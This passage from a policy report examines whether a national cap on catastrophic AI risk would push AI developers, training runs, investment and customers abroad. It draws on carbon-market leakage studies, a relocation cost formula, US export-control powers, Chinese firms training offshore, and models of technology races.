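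Each of these effects describes how much one activity changed because of a carbon market, and none is a leakage rate. The trade studies measure the value or carbon content of goods, and the within-firm studies measure emissions at subsidiaries inside and outside the scheme. The power studies measure generation in neighbouring areas, and the investment studies measure the number or value of investments, such as new foreign subsidiaries.

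A small percentage rise in activity abroad can cause more leakage than a large one if it starts from a much larger base. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carbon market cuts home emissions by 10 million tonnes. Regulated firms double their investment abroad, but the new plants emit only 0.2 million tonnes, so leakage through investment is 2%. Meanwhile, coal plants in neighbouring countries, which already emit 100 million tonnes, raise their output by 5%. That adds 5 million tonnes, so leakage through electricity is 50%.

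Chen and colleagues also warn that the underlying studies used different units. The investment result is strong evidence that carbon markets affected where firms invest, but it is little help in estimating how many tonnes of emissions moved.

The trade result agrees with other surveys. Verde's *The impact of the EU emissions trading system on competitiveness* reviewed statistical studies of the EU market and found that most researchers detected no significant harm to competitiveness, with increased foreign investment in some sectors among the few exceptions. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) studied climate laws more broadly, in 98 countries between 1997 and 2017. They compared the emissions from what each country produced with the emissions from what it consumed, since moving polluting industry abroad would cut only the first. They found no evidence that the laws had increased leakage.

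Studies have reached conflicting results on whether companies shift emissions between their own sites. In China's regional pilot markets, regulated firms moved emissions to sister companies outside the schemes. Under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes in Japan, firms cut emissions at their unregulated sites too. A study of 1,122 multinational companies found no shift out of the EU market between 2007 and 2014. Kanzig, Marenz and Olbert, in *Carbon leakage to developing countries*, found a shift after European governments introduced carbon taxes. European companies' emissions rose in Africa. Their investment in plant and equipment fell at home, but their total investment did not fall.

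### How French manufacturers cut emissions

The most detailed evidence against leakage comes from France. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, matched French manufacturers in the EU carbon market with similar firms outside it and compared how their emissions had changed since 2000. Regulated firms cut emissions by 14% more than the others in the market's first phase (2005–2007) and by 16% more in the second (2008–2012). They detected no fall in the regulated firms' employment or value added (the value of output minus the cost of inputs).

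Finding no detectable fall in value added does not rule out a fall. The first-phase standard errors are wide enough to allow anything from a 20% loss to a 12% gain. The second-phase estimate is more reassuring because it makes a loss of more than about 6% unlikely.

Colmer and colleagues also checked whether firms had exported their emissions. Regulated firms did not import more inputs, switch to more carbon-intensive inputs, or buy more electricity in place of burning fuel themselves. Instead they invested in cleaner production. Their capital stock grew by about 8% in the first phase and 10% in the second relative to other firms, though these estimates are less certain than the ones for emissions.

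The researchers explain the result with a model in which a firm can pay a one-off cost for machinery that uses less energy. At a low carbon price, the firm keeps its old machinery and produces a little less. At a higher price, it buys the new machinery, which lowers its running costs and offsets what it pays for carbon, so it has little reason to leave.

These firms met the cap almost entirely by making production cleaner (an s close to 1 in the formula for AI leakage), so it hardly mattered how dirty foreign factories were. AI developers might do something similar if safety work also made their products more reliable and so recovered some of its cost.

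France may not be typical. Colmer and colleagues report that researchers found a drop in industrial emissions in Norway but not in Germany. The French reductions also seem to have shrunk somewhat in the later years, when the carbon price was between €8 and €15.

### Where firms built new plants

Colmer and colleagues studied existing firms, but a company can keep its French factory and build the next one elsewhere. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, estimated how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm will build there. The working-paper version (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2022), which gives the results in detail, covers about 4,000 firms in the EU carbon market and their investments in new productive capacity from 2005 to 2012.

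They first estimated how heavily each firm relied on energy, and from this how much carbon it would have to pay for in each country. Then they compared those costs with where the firms invested, allowing for distance, language, the size of the economy and other factors that attract investment. Firms were less likely to invest where carbon cost them more, and the effect was strongest for the most polluting investments.

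The total effect was small. If allowances had cost €30 throughout the period instead of an average of €13.52, the EU would have lost about €443 million of investment, or roughly 1%. If firms had received no free allowances, the EU would have lost €73 million, or 0.17%. The free allowances were worth around €27 billion a year at the average price, although the EU didn't hand out all of them to prevent leakage. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti conclude that retaining investment could not on its own justify such generous compensation.

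Two of the study's findings are less comforting. It estimates that the same investment could cause up to 15 times more emissions in a country with no carbon price and cheap coal and oil. In that extreme case, moving 1% of investment abroad would add emissions equal to 15% of what the total investment would have emitted at home. The effect also disappeared when the analysis assigned each firm the typical energy use of its industry. The firms likely to leave were unusual, so industry averages hid them, and averages could hide the riskiest AI developers in the same way.

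Clean Energy Wire reports that the researcher Nicolas Koch found no increase in investment outside the EU for the vast majority of German multinationals in the carbon market. The effect was especially small in energy-intensive sectors, where moving a plant is expensive. The few firms that invested more abroad were in industries with less equipment to move, not in those the EU had listed as at risk of leakage.

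China's pilot markets produced investment leakage faster and at a lower carbon price, which averaged about $5 a tonne. Within three years, researchers could already see firms investing elsewhere. Many could avoid the scheme simply by investing in another region of China.

### Electricity in California and the north-eastern United States

Electricity is the clearest case of displacement. California runs a carbon market, and a group of north-eastern states caps emissions from power plants through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI). Power lines connect both regions to bordering states without a carbon price, so buyers can import electricity from plants that need no allowances.

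Chen and colleagues found that power companies in the regulated area preferred to import electricity, mainly from nearby gas plants, rather than make their coal plants more efficient or switch them to cleaner fuel. This is why generation from plants other than coal shows the larger effect in the table. The interval for that effect just includes zero, so the pooled estimate alone would not prove leakage. But all three studies that looked for a switch from coal to imported gas power under RGGI found one. However, in one of the studies, falling gas prices explained more of the growth in gas power than RGGI did.

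Model estimates of leakage in electricity are similar, which is unusual in this literature. One model's estimate for California's market is 45%. Another's is 42% for a switch from coal to gas, but its creators argue that total leakage could exceed 100%, counting the coal that the United States exported instead of burning and the extra gas extracted worldwide.

Leakage depends heavily on the type of plant that replaces the lost output. A modern gas plant emits less than half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a typical coal plant. Even if imported power from modern gas plants replaced every unit that coal plants in the scheme stopped producing, leakage in the power sector would stay below 50%. In the AI formula, d would be 1 and r would be less than 0.5. If the replacement plants burned coal with the same efficiency, leakage would be 100%.

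Leakage also depends on how the power sector is regulated. Chen and colleagues think leakage through the power trade is less likely in China, where transmission and distribution are state-regulated monopolies, than in the American market, where buyers can go to the cheapest seller.

### Why observed leakage is small

The EU's free allowances protected its industry from most of the cost of carbon. According to DevelopmentAid, about 90% of allowances for iron and steel and 78% for aluminium were still free in 2025. But D'Arcangelo and Galeotti estimate that ending free allocation would have driven away only €73 million of investment. This suggests that free allocation was not the main reason firms stayed, at least while allowances were cheap.

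Low prices probably mattered more. Energy and carbon were a small part of most manufacturers' costs, and some firms passed the carbon price on to their customers. A recession or a change in demand affected their trade far more. Yet investment leaked from the Chinese pilots at $5 a tonne, so firms may leave even when the price is low if moving is easy.

Heavy industry is often hard to move. Cement is expensive to ship over long distances relative to its selling price, so a foreign plant with no carbon price may still be unable to compete. A steel mill lasts for decades, so its owner may not decide where to build the next one until long after a carbon market begins. Most trade studies of the EU market end before or during its third phase, which ran from 2013 to 2020. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* examined foreign investment in that phase, when the rules were stricter,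 and found investment and emissions moving outside the market.

Studies can also find small effects because of how they measure them. Carbon prices changed little for much of the period, so their effect is hard to separate from everything else that affects trade. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, used energy prices instead, which vary much more between countries and industries. In their data for 38 countries, a 10% rise in an industry's energy price cut its emissions by about 5% and the carbon in its exports by about 3%, but barely changed the carbon in imports. They infer that domestic customers tend to stay with domestic producers while foreign customers switch, and they conclude that leakage could be larger than earlier estimates suggest.

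The conditions that kept leakage low in Europe are also ending. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy, notes that the EU cap is tightening quickly and that firms have used up most of the surplus allowances. Under current rules, the supply of new allowances would fall to zero towards the end of the 2030s. The European record therefore mostly shows what happens under a loose cap with generous free allowances, and a risk cap meant to prevent a catastrophe would probably be tighter.

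### Which cases resemble AI

Leakage in steel and cement is a poor guide to leakage in hosted AI models, because a customer can reach a model in another country over the internet at almost no transport cost, much as a utility can buy power from the next state. The customer may also be able to switch suppliers quickly, since no factory has to be rebuilt. Distance would therefore protect AI developers much less than it protected European manufacturers.

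Like a steel mill, a data centre can be built abroad but is hard to move afterwards. But a developer can do its next training run in a different data centre, and it makes that choice far more often than a steelmaker chooses a site. It can also copy a trained model to another country by file transfer. In these respects developers resemble the mobile German firms more than the energy-intensive ones, even though they spend heavily on equipment.

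The evidence from electricity and investment is therefore the most relevant to AI, and trade in goods the least. Economists also found leakage, or had good reason to suspect it, in electricity and investment, so a government planning a risk cap should not use the near-zero effect on European trade as its forecast.

But AI models, unlike units of electricity, differ in quality. A customer who needs the best model may prefer an expensive domestic one to a cheaper, weaker foreign one. That would reduce leakage while domestic developers kept a clear lead, but the effect would shrink as foreign developers caught up.

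Gas plants near the RGGI states also had spare capacity, so they could raise their output soon after prices changed, whereas developers outside an American cap would be short of chips.

Risk also doesn't rise with use the way emissions do. A gas plant emits more carbon for every extra unit of electricity it sells. If a foreign developer has already trained a model, serving more customers may add some risk of misuse, but the danger of training that model has already passed. The larger effect would come later, if the extra revenue paid for a more powerful model the developer could not otherwise have afforded. A regulator who looked for leakage only in the first year after a cap might see almost none.

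In the American power market, leakage shifted generation to cleaner plants, but the developer that picks up lost AI business may not be safer than the one that gave it up.

Risk permits could also cost far more than carbon permits relative to the activity they cover. At the worked example's price of $60 million per basis point, a training run that carried 10 basis points of risk would need $600 million of permits. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a tight risk cap could give a developer a much stronger reason to move than a €13 carbon price gave a French manufacturer.

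## Whether developers and training runs would move abroad

A tight cap would give developers a strong reason to move, but they can act on it only if they can get their company, computing or money out of the country. A developer could move its headquarters, staff and model weights to a place without a cap. It could also keep its headquarters at home and rent or build a data centre abroad for a particular training run. The slowest route is to leave existing operations at home and put only new investment, such as the next data centre, abroad.

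How much a developer saves by moving depends on how the law defines the risk it covers. If developers need permits only for risk they create within the country, they can avoid them by renting data centres abroad. If every company headquartered in the country needs permits for its training runs anywhere in the world, training abroad saves nothing, and the company would have to move its headquarters. A law could apply both tests, so that a company that moved its headquarters abroad would still need permits for what it did in domestic data centres.

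### When moving would pay

A developer gains by leaving if the permit costs it avoids exceed the cost of moving and the profit it gives up abroad, allowing for the chance that the government stops it. The expected gain is

(1 − q) × T × (P − K) − M − q × F, where

- P is the permit bill the developer avoids each year;
- K is the profit it loses each year because it has fewer chips or customers abroad;
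- T is the number of years it expects the saving to last;
- M is the one-off cost of moving;
- q is the probability that the government stops the move;
- F is what the developer loses if that happens, for example because the government freezes its accounts.

Suppose a permit costs $200 million per basis point and a developer creates 10 basis points of risk a year. It would pay $2 billion a year for permits. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. The permits would cost about 3% of that, though a larger share of any profit. If each dollar of lost sales reduced such a developer's profit by 50 cents, losing about 6% of its sales by moving abroad would cancel the saving on permits. A developer that expected to lose more than that would stay even if moving were free and nobody tried to stop it.

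The table shows some cases over five years, in billions of dollars. All the values except the revenue figure are invented. F is $5 billion, about a month's revenue.

| Case | P | K | M | q | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaves and the government does nothing | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 | +4.5 |
| Company leaves, with a 50% chance that the government stops it | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −1.75 |
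| Company leaves and loses 10% of its revenue | 2.0 | 3.25 | 3.0 | 0 | −9.25 |
| Only training moves (6 of the 10 basis points) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | +4.7 |
| Only training moves, but the cap covers foreign runs | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | −1.3 |

Moving only the training runs saves less on permits than leaving the country, but it costs so much less that the developer gains slightly more. In the first case, the developer would stay if it put the chance of a government block above 36%.

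The decision to leave is all or nothing, so a small rise in the permit price can cause a developer to leave. With the values in the first row, leaving becomes worthwhile at $110 million per basis point, so the developer stays at $100 million and moves all its activity abroad at $120 million. Faivre and Cen (2026) likewise argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a small change in a tax on AI companies can cause a large change in behaviour when a firm faces a threshold decision such as relocation. A regulator that had seen no departures at a low permit price would therefore know little about how many developers would leave at a higher one.

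Free permits reduce a developer's incentive to move abroad only if it loses them by moving. Suppose the government gives a developer eight of its ten permits. If it loses them by moving, it saves only the $400 million a year it was paying for the other two. If it can keep them and sell them to developers that stay, it also earns $1.6 billion a year, so it has as much reason to move as a developer that bought all ten.

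The government would also have to withdraw the permits that a departing developer no longer needs. Suppose the cap is 60 basis points and a developer that creates 10 of them leaves. If the government keeps issuing 60 permits, the remaining developers can use them all, and total risk at home and abroad rises to 70. If it withdraws 10, home risk falls to 50 and the total stays at 60, provided the developer is no more dangerous abroad than at home. However, leaving those permits on the market would lower their price and make the next departure less likely.

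### Why American developers probably cannot leave

The chance that the US government would block a developer from moving abroad may be close to 100%. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad to escape the government's control altogether, and that the president could block most of that without asking Congress.

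The chips come under the Export Administration Regulations, which set out which American goods and technology need a licence to go abroad. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps the chip. The president can tighten these rules by executive order, and the government has already used them to cut off the Chinese company Huawei.

To restrict the movement of money and intellectual property, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research expects that the loss of frontier AI from American control would qualify, since presidents have interpreted the phrase broadly. Almost any move abroad involves some foreign transaction,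 so the law would apply even to a company that left its chips behind. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison. A court had recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood Research considers that a different matter because the tariffs were taxes, not outright restrictions.

A company could hardly move abroad in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know, and the company would have to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. Cloud providers, banks and shipping firms that helped would be breaking the law too.

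A company's remaining option is to abandon everything it has in the United States and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks the company would lose its competitive position unless it were already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Chip manufacturers abroad rely on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them to refuse the company's orders. Every large international bank wants to do business in the United States and could face similar pressure, so the company might struggle even to pay salaries.

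Redwood Research also expects the government to use these powers. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called AI dominance a national security imperative, and the Biden administration had wanted the technology to stay in the country. If Redwood is right, a $2 billion permit bill would not be worth leaving to avoid. In the formula, q would be close to 1 and F could be most of the company's value.

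According to Redwood Research, AI companies have threatened to relocate when governments proposed to regulate them. A government that knows it can block such a move can give less weight to the threat when it sets the cap.

### Where the argument is weaker

The argument assumes a president who wants to stop the company, and presidents can loosen export controls as easily as they tighten them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, replaced its presumption of denial for sales of certain chips to China with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Redwood Research replies that chip sales benefit American companies and the government can cut them off later, while a developer's departure would benefit nobody in the United States and would be hard to reverse.

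That reply is fairly convincing for a government that chose to adopt a cap, because it would want the cap to work. A later government that opposed the cap might let developers leave, but it might also issue more permits or stop enforcing the cap, and then no developer would need to leave.

A more serious weakness is that avoiding a risk cap is much easier than escaping the American government. One reply to Redwood Research is that a company could move to Europe and keep renting American data centres, so it would have no chips to export. The essay grants that a company relying on American cloud providers would remain within the government's reach, but that matters only if the government uses that power to enforce the cap.

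Cloud providers could help enforce a cap. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that providers check who their large customers are, keep records of the computing they use, and refuse service to those that break the rules. Providers could probably tell, mostly from data they already collect, whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it has used. Without seeing the customer's code and data, they could not confirm details such as whether it had run a particular safety test. A provider could report that a developer that had moved abroad was doing a large training run in the United States, but an assessor would still have to work out how many basis points of catastrophic risk the run carried. Heim and colleagues add that many countries would need to adopt such oversight, because otherwise AI work could move to places with weaker rules.

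The law on model weights also looks looser than Redwood Research's essay suggests when it says that moving intellectual property out of the country would be illegal. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an export control on the weights of advanced models in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The government might have to use emergency powers or write a new control to stop a company from copying a model to a foreign subsidiary. Copying is also much harder to detect than shipping chips.

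Employees can leave as individuals, and Redwood Research accepts that the government probably couldn't stop them from taking their own money. But it thinks the knowledge in their heads would not be enough for them to compete with the companies they left.

The biggest limitation is that the argument applies to the United States, since most of the powers in the essay depend on American control of chips, cloud computing and banking. Britain or France could try to block a company's transactions, but neither could cut it off from the world's chip supply, and the company might already train its models in a foreign data centre. For a cap in a smaller country, q could be close to zero. Developers would then stay because of their customers, staff and investors, or because the permits were cheap.

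American power over chips reduces the number of places a developer could go. In 2024 the US government forced the Emirati AI company G42 to sell its stakes in Chinese firms to keep its access to Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. A country that hosted an American developer against the US government's wishes could expect similar pressure. That pressure would not apply if the United States had no objection to the move, for example if a developer left Britain to avoid a British cap.

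### Training abroad while the company stays

The best evidence that companies can move training abroad without relocating comes from China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and Chinese companies then steadily increased their training abroad, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were among those training their newest models in South-east Asia. They typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran, which American law allowed at the time.

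ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Malaysian cluster whose hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, The Decoder reports. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

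This shows that a company can move its frontier training within months when it has a strong enough reason. But the Chinese companies were moving towards better chips, so K in the formula was negative for them. An American developer that trained abroad to avoid permits would be moving away from the world's largest concentration of AI computing. The Chinese experience is therefore closer to an upper limit on relocation under an American cap than a forecast of it. It is a better guide for a country whose developers already rent much of their computing abroad.

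Some training stayed in China. The Irish Times reports that DeepSeek trained its models there, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans. Chinese law also stops companies from sending private data abroad, so a company that adapts a model to a Chinese client's data must do so in China. A country with similar data rules would keep some training at home, though probably not the largest runs, which do not depend on one client's records.

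In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that requires a licence to supply these chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre gives a company from China or another restricted country access to computing above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power in American export law. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ByteDance planned a Malaysian cluster with 48 times as many chips, of a more powerful type.

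The rule closes some ways around it. It adds together the computing power of linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid the rule by splitting its work among several sites, and it applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers a third party that trains a model and then supplies it to a restricted company. Companies already selling this much computing to restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence.

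Chinese developers felt the effects within weeks. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that without foreign computing, each major release could take more than a year instead of six months.

For a risk cap, the method of American chip controls matters more than their effect on China. The controls depend on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips go. In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) restated that advanced chips require a licence for any company that is headquartered in a restricted country or whose ultimate parent is. A government with a risk cap could use the same test and require permits for training runs by any company that is headquartered at home or whose parent is, wherever the data centre is. In the last row of the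 table, this turns a gain of $4.7 billion from training abroad into a loss.

Without such a test, an American developer could train abroad fairly easily. The November rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks smuggling is likely. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters abroad. Under these rules, a cap that covered only training within the United States would encourage developers to keep their headquarters there and train elsewhere.

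Whether a government can regulate computing abroad for long is less certain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to say that providing computing power was a service outside export controls. The agency had also backed a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. A court might therefore find that the chip rule exceeds the agency's authority. A risk cap would be on firmer legal ground if the law creating it explicitly covered foreign training runs. The cap would also bind the home company directly, whereas the chip rule has to work through foreign data centres.

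Enforcement would still depend on the regulator finding out about the runs. The regulator can inspect a domestic company's offices, accounts and employees, but the company could pay a separate foreign company to train a model and then buy the model from it. The American rule deals with this by covering computing supplied "to or for" a restricted company. A cap would need similar wording, or the developer could claim that the run belonged to the foreign company.

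### New data centres and where companies put them

New investment is the hardest to track, because a company can build its next data centre abroad without announcing a move. Evidence from carbon markets suggests it is also the most likely to shift. But a foreign data centre adds no leakage by itself. If the cap covers a company's runs everywhere, the company owes the same permits for a run in Malaysia as for one in Texas. The risk rises only if the company or its tenants use the data centre for activity outside the cap.

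Data-centre investment appears to have moved from Singapore to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. Singapore is among several places that have temporarily halted or restricted new data centres because of their demand for power and land, and such pauses may push data centres into less regulated areas, according to *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025), a report for the German Environment Agency. Johor has 16 of Malaysia's 27 newly built data centres, according to digital ministry figures reported in Vietnamese by Báo Mới in *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tìm cách lách lệnh hạn chế chip AI*. Malaysia approved about $30 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved.

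These figures do not show how much of the growth Singapore's restrictions caused. Báo Mới credits Malaysia's cheap electricity and undersea cables, and Chinese companies' search for advanced chips brought in more demand. Singapore still has about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Johor shows that a nearby place with land, power and good connections can quickly take on a great deal of computing. If a small country with a risk cap has such a neighbour, it should expect new data centres to go there.

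Schmid and colleagues judged that Europe's carbon price would probably drive a moderate amount of AI computing abroad. They assumed that companies could in principle shift 60% of training and 40% of everyday model use to another country in 2024. Everyday use is less mobile because some customers need very fast answers. The main obstacle was a lack of spare capacity. Experts told them that AI chips were busy at least 80% of the time, so data centres elsewhere could absorb no more than about a fifth of the world's AI computing. These percentages are assumptions and expert opinion. A frontier training run would be harder to move than the percentages suggest, because it needs a huge number of chips together rather than spare hours scattered among many sites.

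The carbon price was also a small cost for AI companies. Schmid and colleagues cite estimates that energy made up 6% of the cost of developing GPT-4 and 4% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They calculate that the rise in carbon prices between 2018 and 2021 raised the electricity costs of German data centres by at most about 11%. At that rate, the carbon price would add less than 1% to the cost of developing a model, or perhaps 2% at German electricity prices. By contrast, $2 billion of risk permits would add 40% to the cost of a $5 billion run.

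Some of Schmid and colleagues' other reasons for expecting little leakage would also be weaker under a risk cap. They argue that AI companies are competing for market share and care more about getting enough computing than about its price. An expert they interviewed had seen no major shift of rented data-centre capacity out of Europe even when electricity prices soared in 2022 and 2023. But a carbon price makes computing only slightly more expensive, which a company that puts growth first would tolerate. A strict risk cap can stop that company from training its next model, so it might move. Over the longer term, Schmid and colleagues think companies are more likely to build new data centres elsewhere than to shift existing work, especially if competition between data centres increases.

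Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres give companies a reason to move computing to another state or country, and that taxes on electricity or water could have the same effect. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. If companies began building new data centres in neighbouring states instead, that would be some of the first direct evidence of how readily they move AI computing. The response to a national cap would probably be weaker, since a company can cross a state border without changing its legal system, currency or export rules.

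Faivre and Cen suggest coordinating taxes between jurisdictions, or taxing the use of AI services, because customers are harder to move than computers. A tax on use would leave a gap that matters for catastrophic risk, because it is usually charged on each request to a model. It would largely miss the training that produces the model, and companies could shift work to forms of computing that it does not count. Obligations triggered by domestic sales would have the same problem unless they also took account of how the developer trained the model.

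A government could also require companies to keep a minimum share of their computing at home. Redwood Research notes that the Biden administration adopted such a rule, which would have required companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States, but the government later rescinded it. Such a rule would limit how much new investment moved abroad, but a company could still do its riskiest training run on the half it was allowed to put there.

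## Whether foreign developers would fill the gap

Displacement could raise risk abroad even if nobody left the country. Foreign developers could win customers that home developers turned away, buy chips that home developers no longer needed, and hire researchers whose projects the cap had stopped. They could also change their speed or safety effort because the leading country had slowed down. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from formal models, which give conflicting results on speed and safety effort.

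### Customers who switch

Customers who switch to a foreign model may not have to pay for it. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) points out that anyone with an internet connection can get fairly capable open models for free. According to Abiri, about 66% of the foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) released in 2023 were open, up from 44% a year earlier.

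How many customers switch to foreign developers depends on which activities use up permits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival AI programmes whose developers divide their chips among serving customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. If serving customers does not use up permits, a developer that cancels a training run to save them can use the freed chips to serve more customers at lower prices. It could keep most of its customers until a foreign model became clearly better. If serving customers also uses up permits, the developer has to raise its prices or limit access, which gives customers a reason to switch at once.

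The foreign developers that gain these customers also have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power. A foreign developer that moved a fifth of its research chips to new customers would slow its research by about 11%. But if the new revenue later let it double its research chips, its research would run 41% faster than before. A shift of customers to foreign developers could therefore lower outside risk at first and raise it later.

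### Cheaper chips

If a risk cap led home developers to order fewer chips, chips could become cheaper abroad, as fuel does under a carbon price.

Suppose home developers order 100,000 fewer chips and foreign buyers make up a quarter of the market. Suppose also that for each 1% fall in the price, foreign buyers order 1% more and manufacturers produce 1% less. If other buyers at home don't respond, the price falls until foreign buyers order 20,000 more chips and manufacturers make 80,000 fewer. If manufacturers could not cut production, all 100,000 would go abroad.

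Extra chips would speed up foreign research less than proportionally. Under Gan's assumption, a foreign developer with 20% more research chips would do its own research about 10% faster. In his example, it would then catch up only about half a month sooner with a leader that had stopped.

The cap might not reduce chip orders. Gan assumes that the leader's stock of chips keeps growing even during a pause in capability research, because the leader can use the chips to serve customers and do safety work. He acknowledges that slower development could change how much companies invest.

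### Researchers and methods

Some researchers might go abroad if a cap stopped their work at home. Abiri reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. He adds that confidentiality agreements protect particular secrets but not the general skills people take to a new employer.

Methods spread as well, but a leader that slows down produces fewer new ones for others to copy. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader (diffusion). Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. The follower therefore takes longer to catch up with a leader that has stopped than you would expect from the size of the lead.

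If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the relationship is

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the progress the follower makes through diffusion divided by the progress it makes through its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion contributes four times as much, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2. A follower six months behind would need a year to catch up.

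Gan inferred u rather than measuring it, starting from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a leader four to eight months ahead could stop for about a year before its rival caught up. Under the constant-speed formula, diffusion would account for 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. In his full model, where the lead is six months and research accelerates, diffusion accounts for 81%.

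Diffusion on that scale would support the view that a home cap slows foreign developers too, but Abiri gives a reason for doubt. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model with a training run that cost about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, although its total development costs were probably much higher. A follower that makes such gains through its own engineering depends less on the leader. In Gan's model, a follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in six months instead of twelve.

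### Whether rivals speed up or relax

In formal models of technology races, a rival's response to a leader that slows down depends mainly on how far behind the rival is, how much it would gain by winning, and how dangerous it believes the technology to be.

A 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, gives one reason to expect rivals to race less hard. In the model, each developer can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same. A leader that had to keep its safety standards high would put less pressure on its rivals. But a rival that had little chance of winning before might now think it could win, and cut its own safety to do so.

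*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by the political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors, examines how states' knowledge of their positions in a race affects the risk of disaster. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk, while states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to win. A cap that turned a distant rival into a close one could therefore make that rival more dangerous, even if the rival gained no extra chips.

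The paper also notes that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. A home government could reduce this danger by letting other countries check that its developers had slowed down.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. They find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. That would make American restraint safer while China remained well behind. But the finding doesn't cover a capable and highly hostile laggard, and a cap that let the laggard catch up would remove its reason to wait.

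*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between a complete pause and a maximum. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and both firms face a chance of disaster whenever the more advanced one is above it. In both strategies the paper focuses on, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, whether or not the leader pauses. A national cap would not make such a rival go faster, because it would already be at maximum speed.

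Once the firms are level, they race if the risk is low. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by changing its strategy. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that are level in the race would earn more by keeping to the safety threshold than by racing forever only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g) × (α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of development, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety progresses at half the maximum speed, the hazard must exceed 5% a year, which is an annual probability of about 490 basis points. Profit-seeking rivals would therefore have no joint interest in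 slowing down at the 100 basis points in the earlier permit example. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and a government that also counted its citizens' lives would prefer restraint at a much lower risk.

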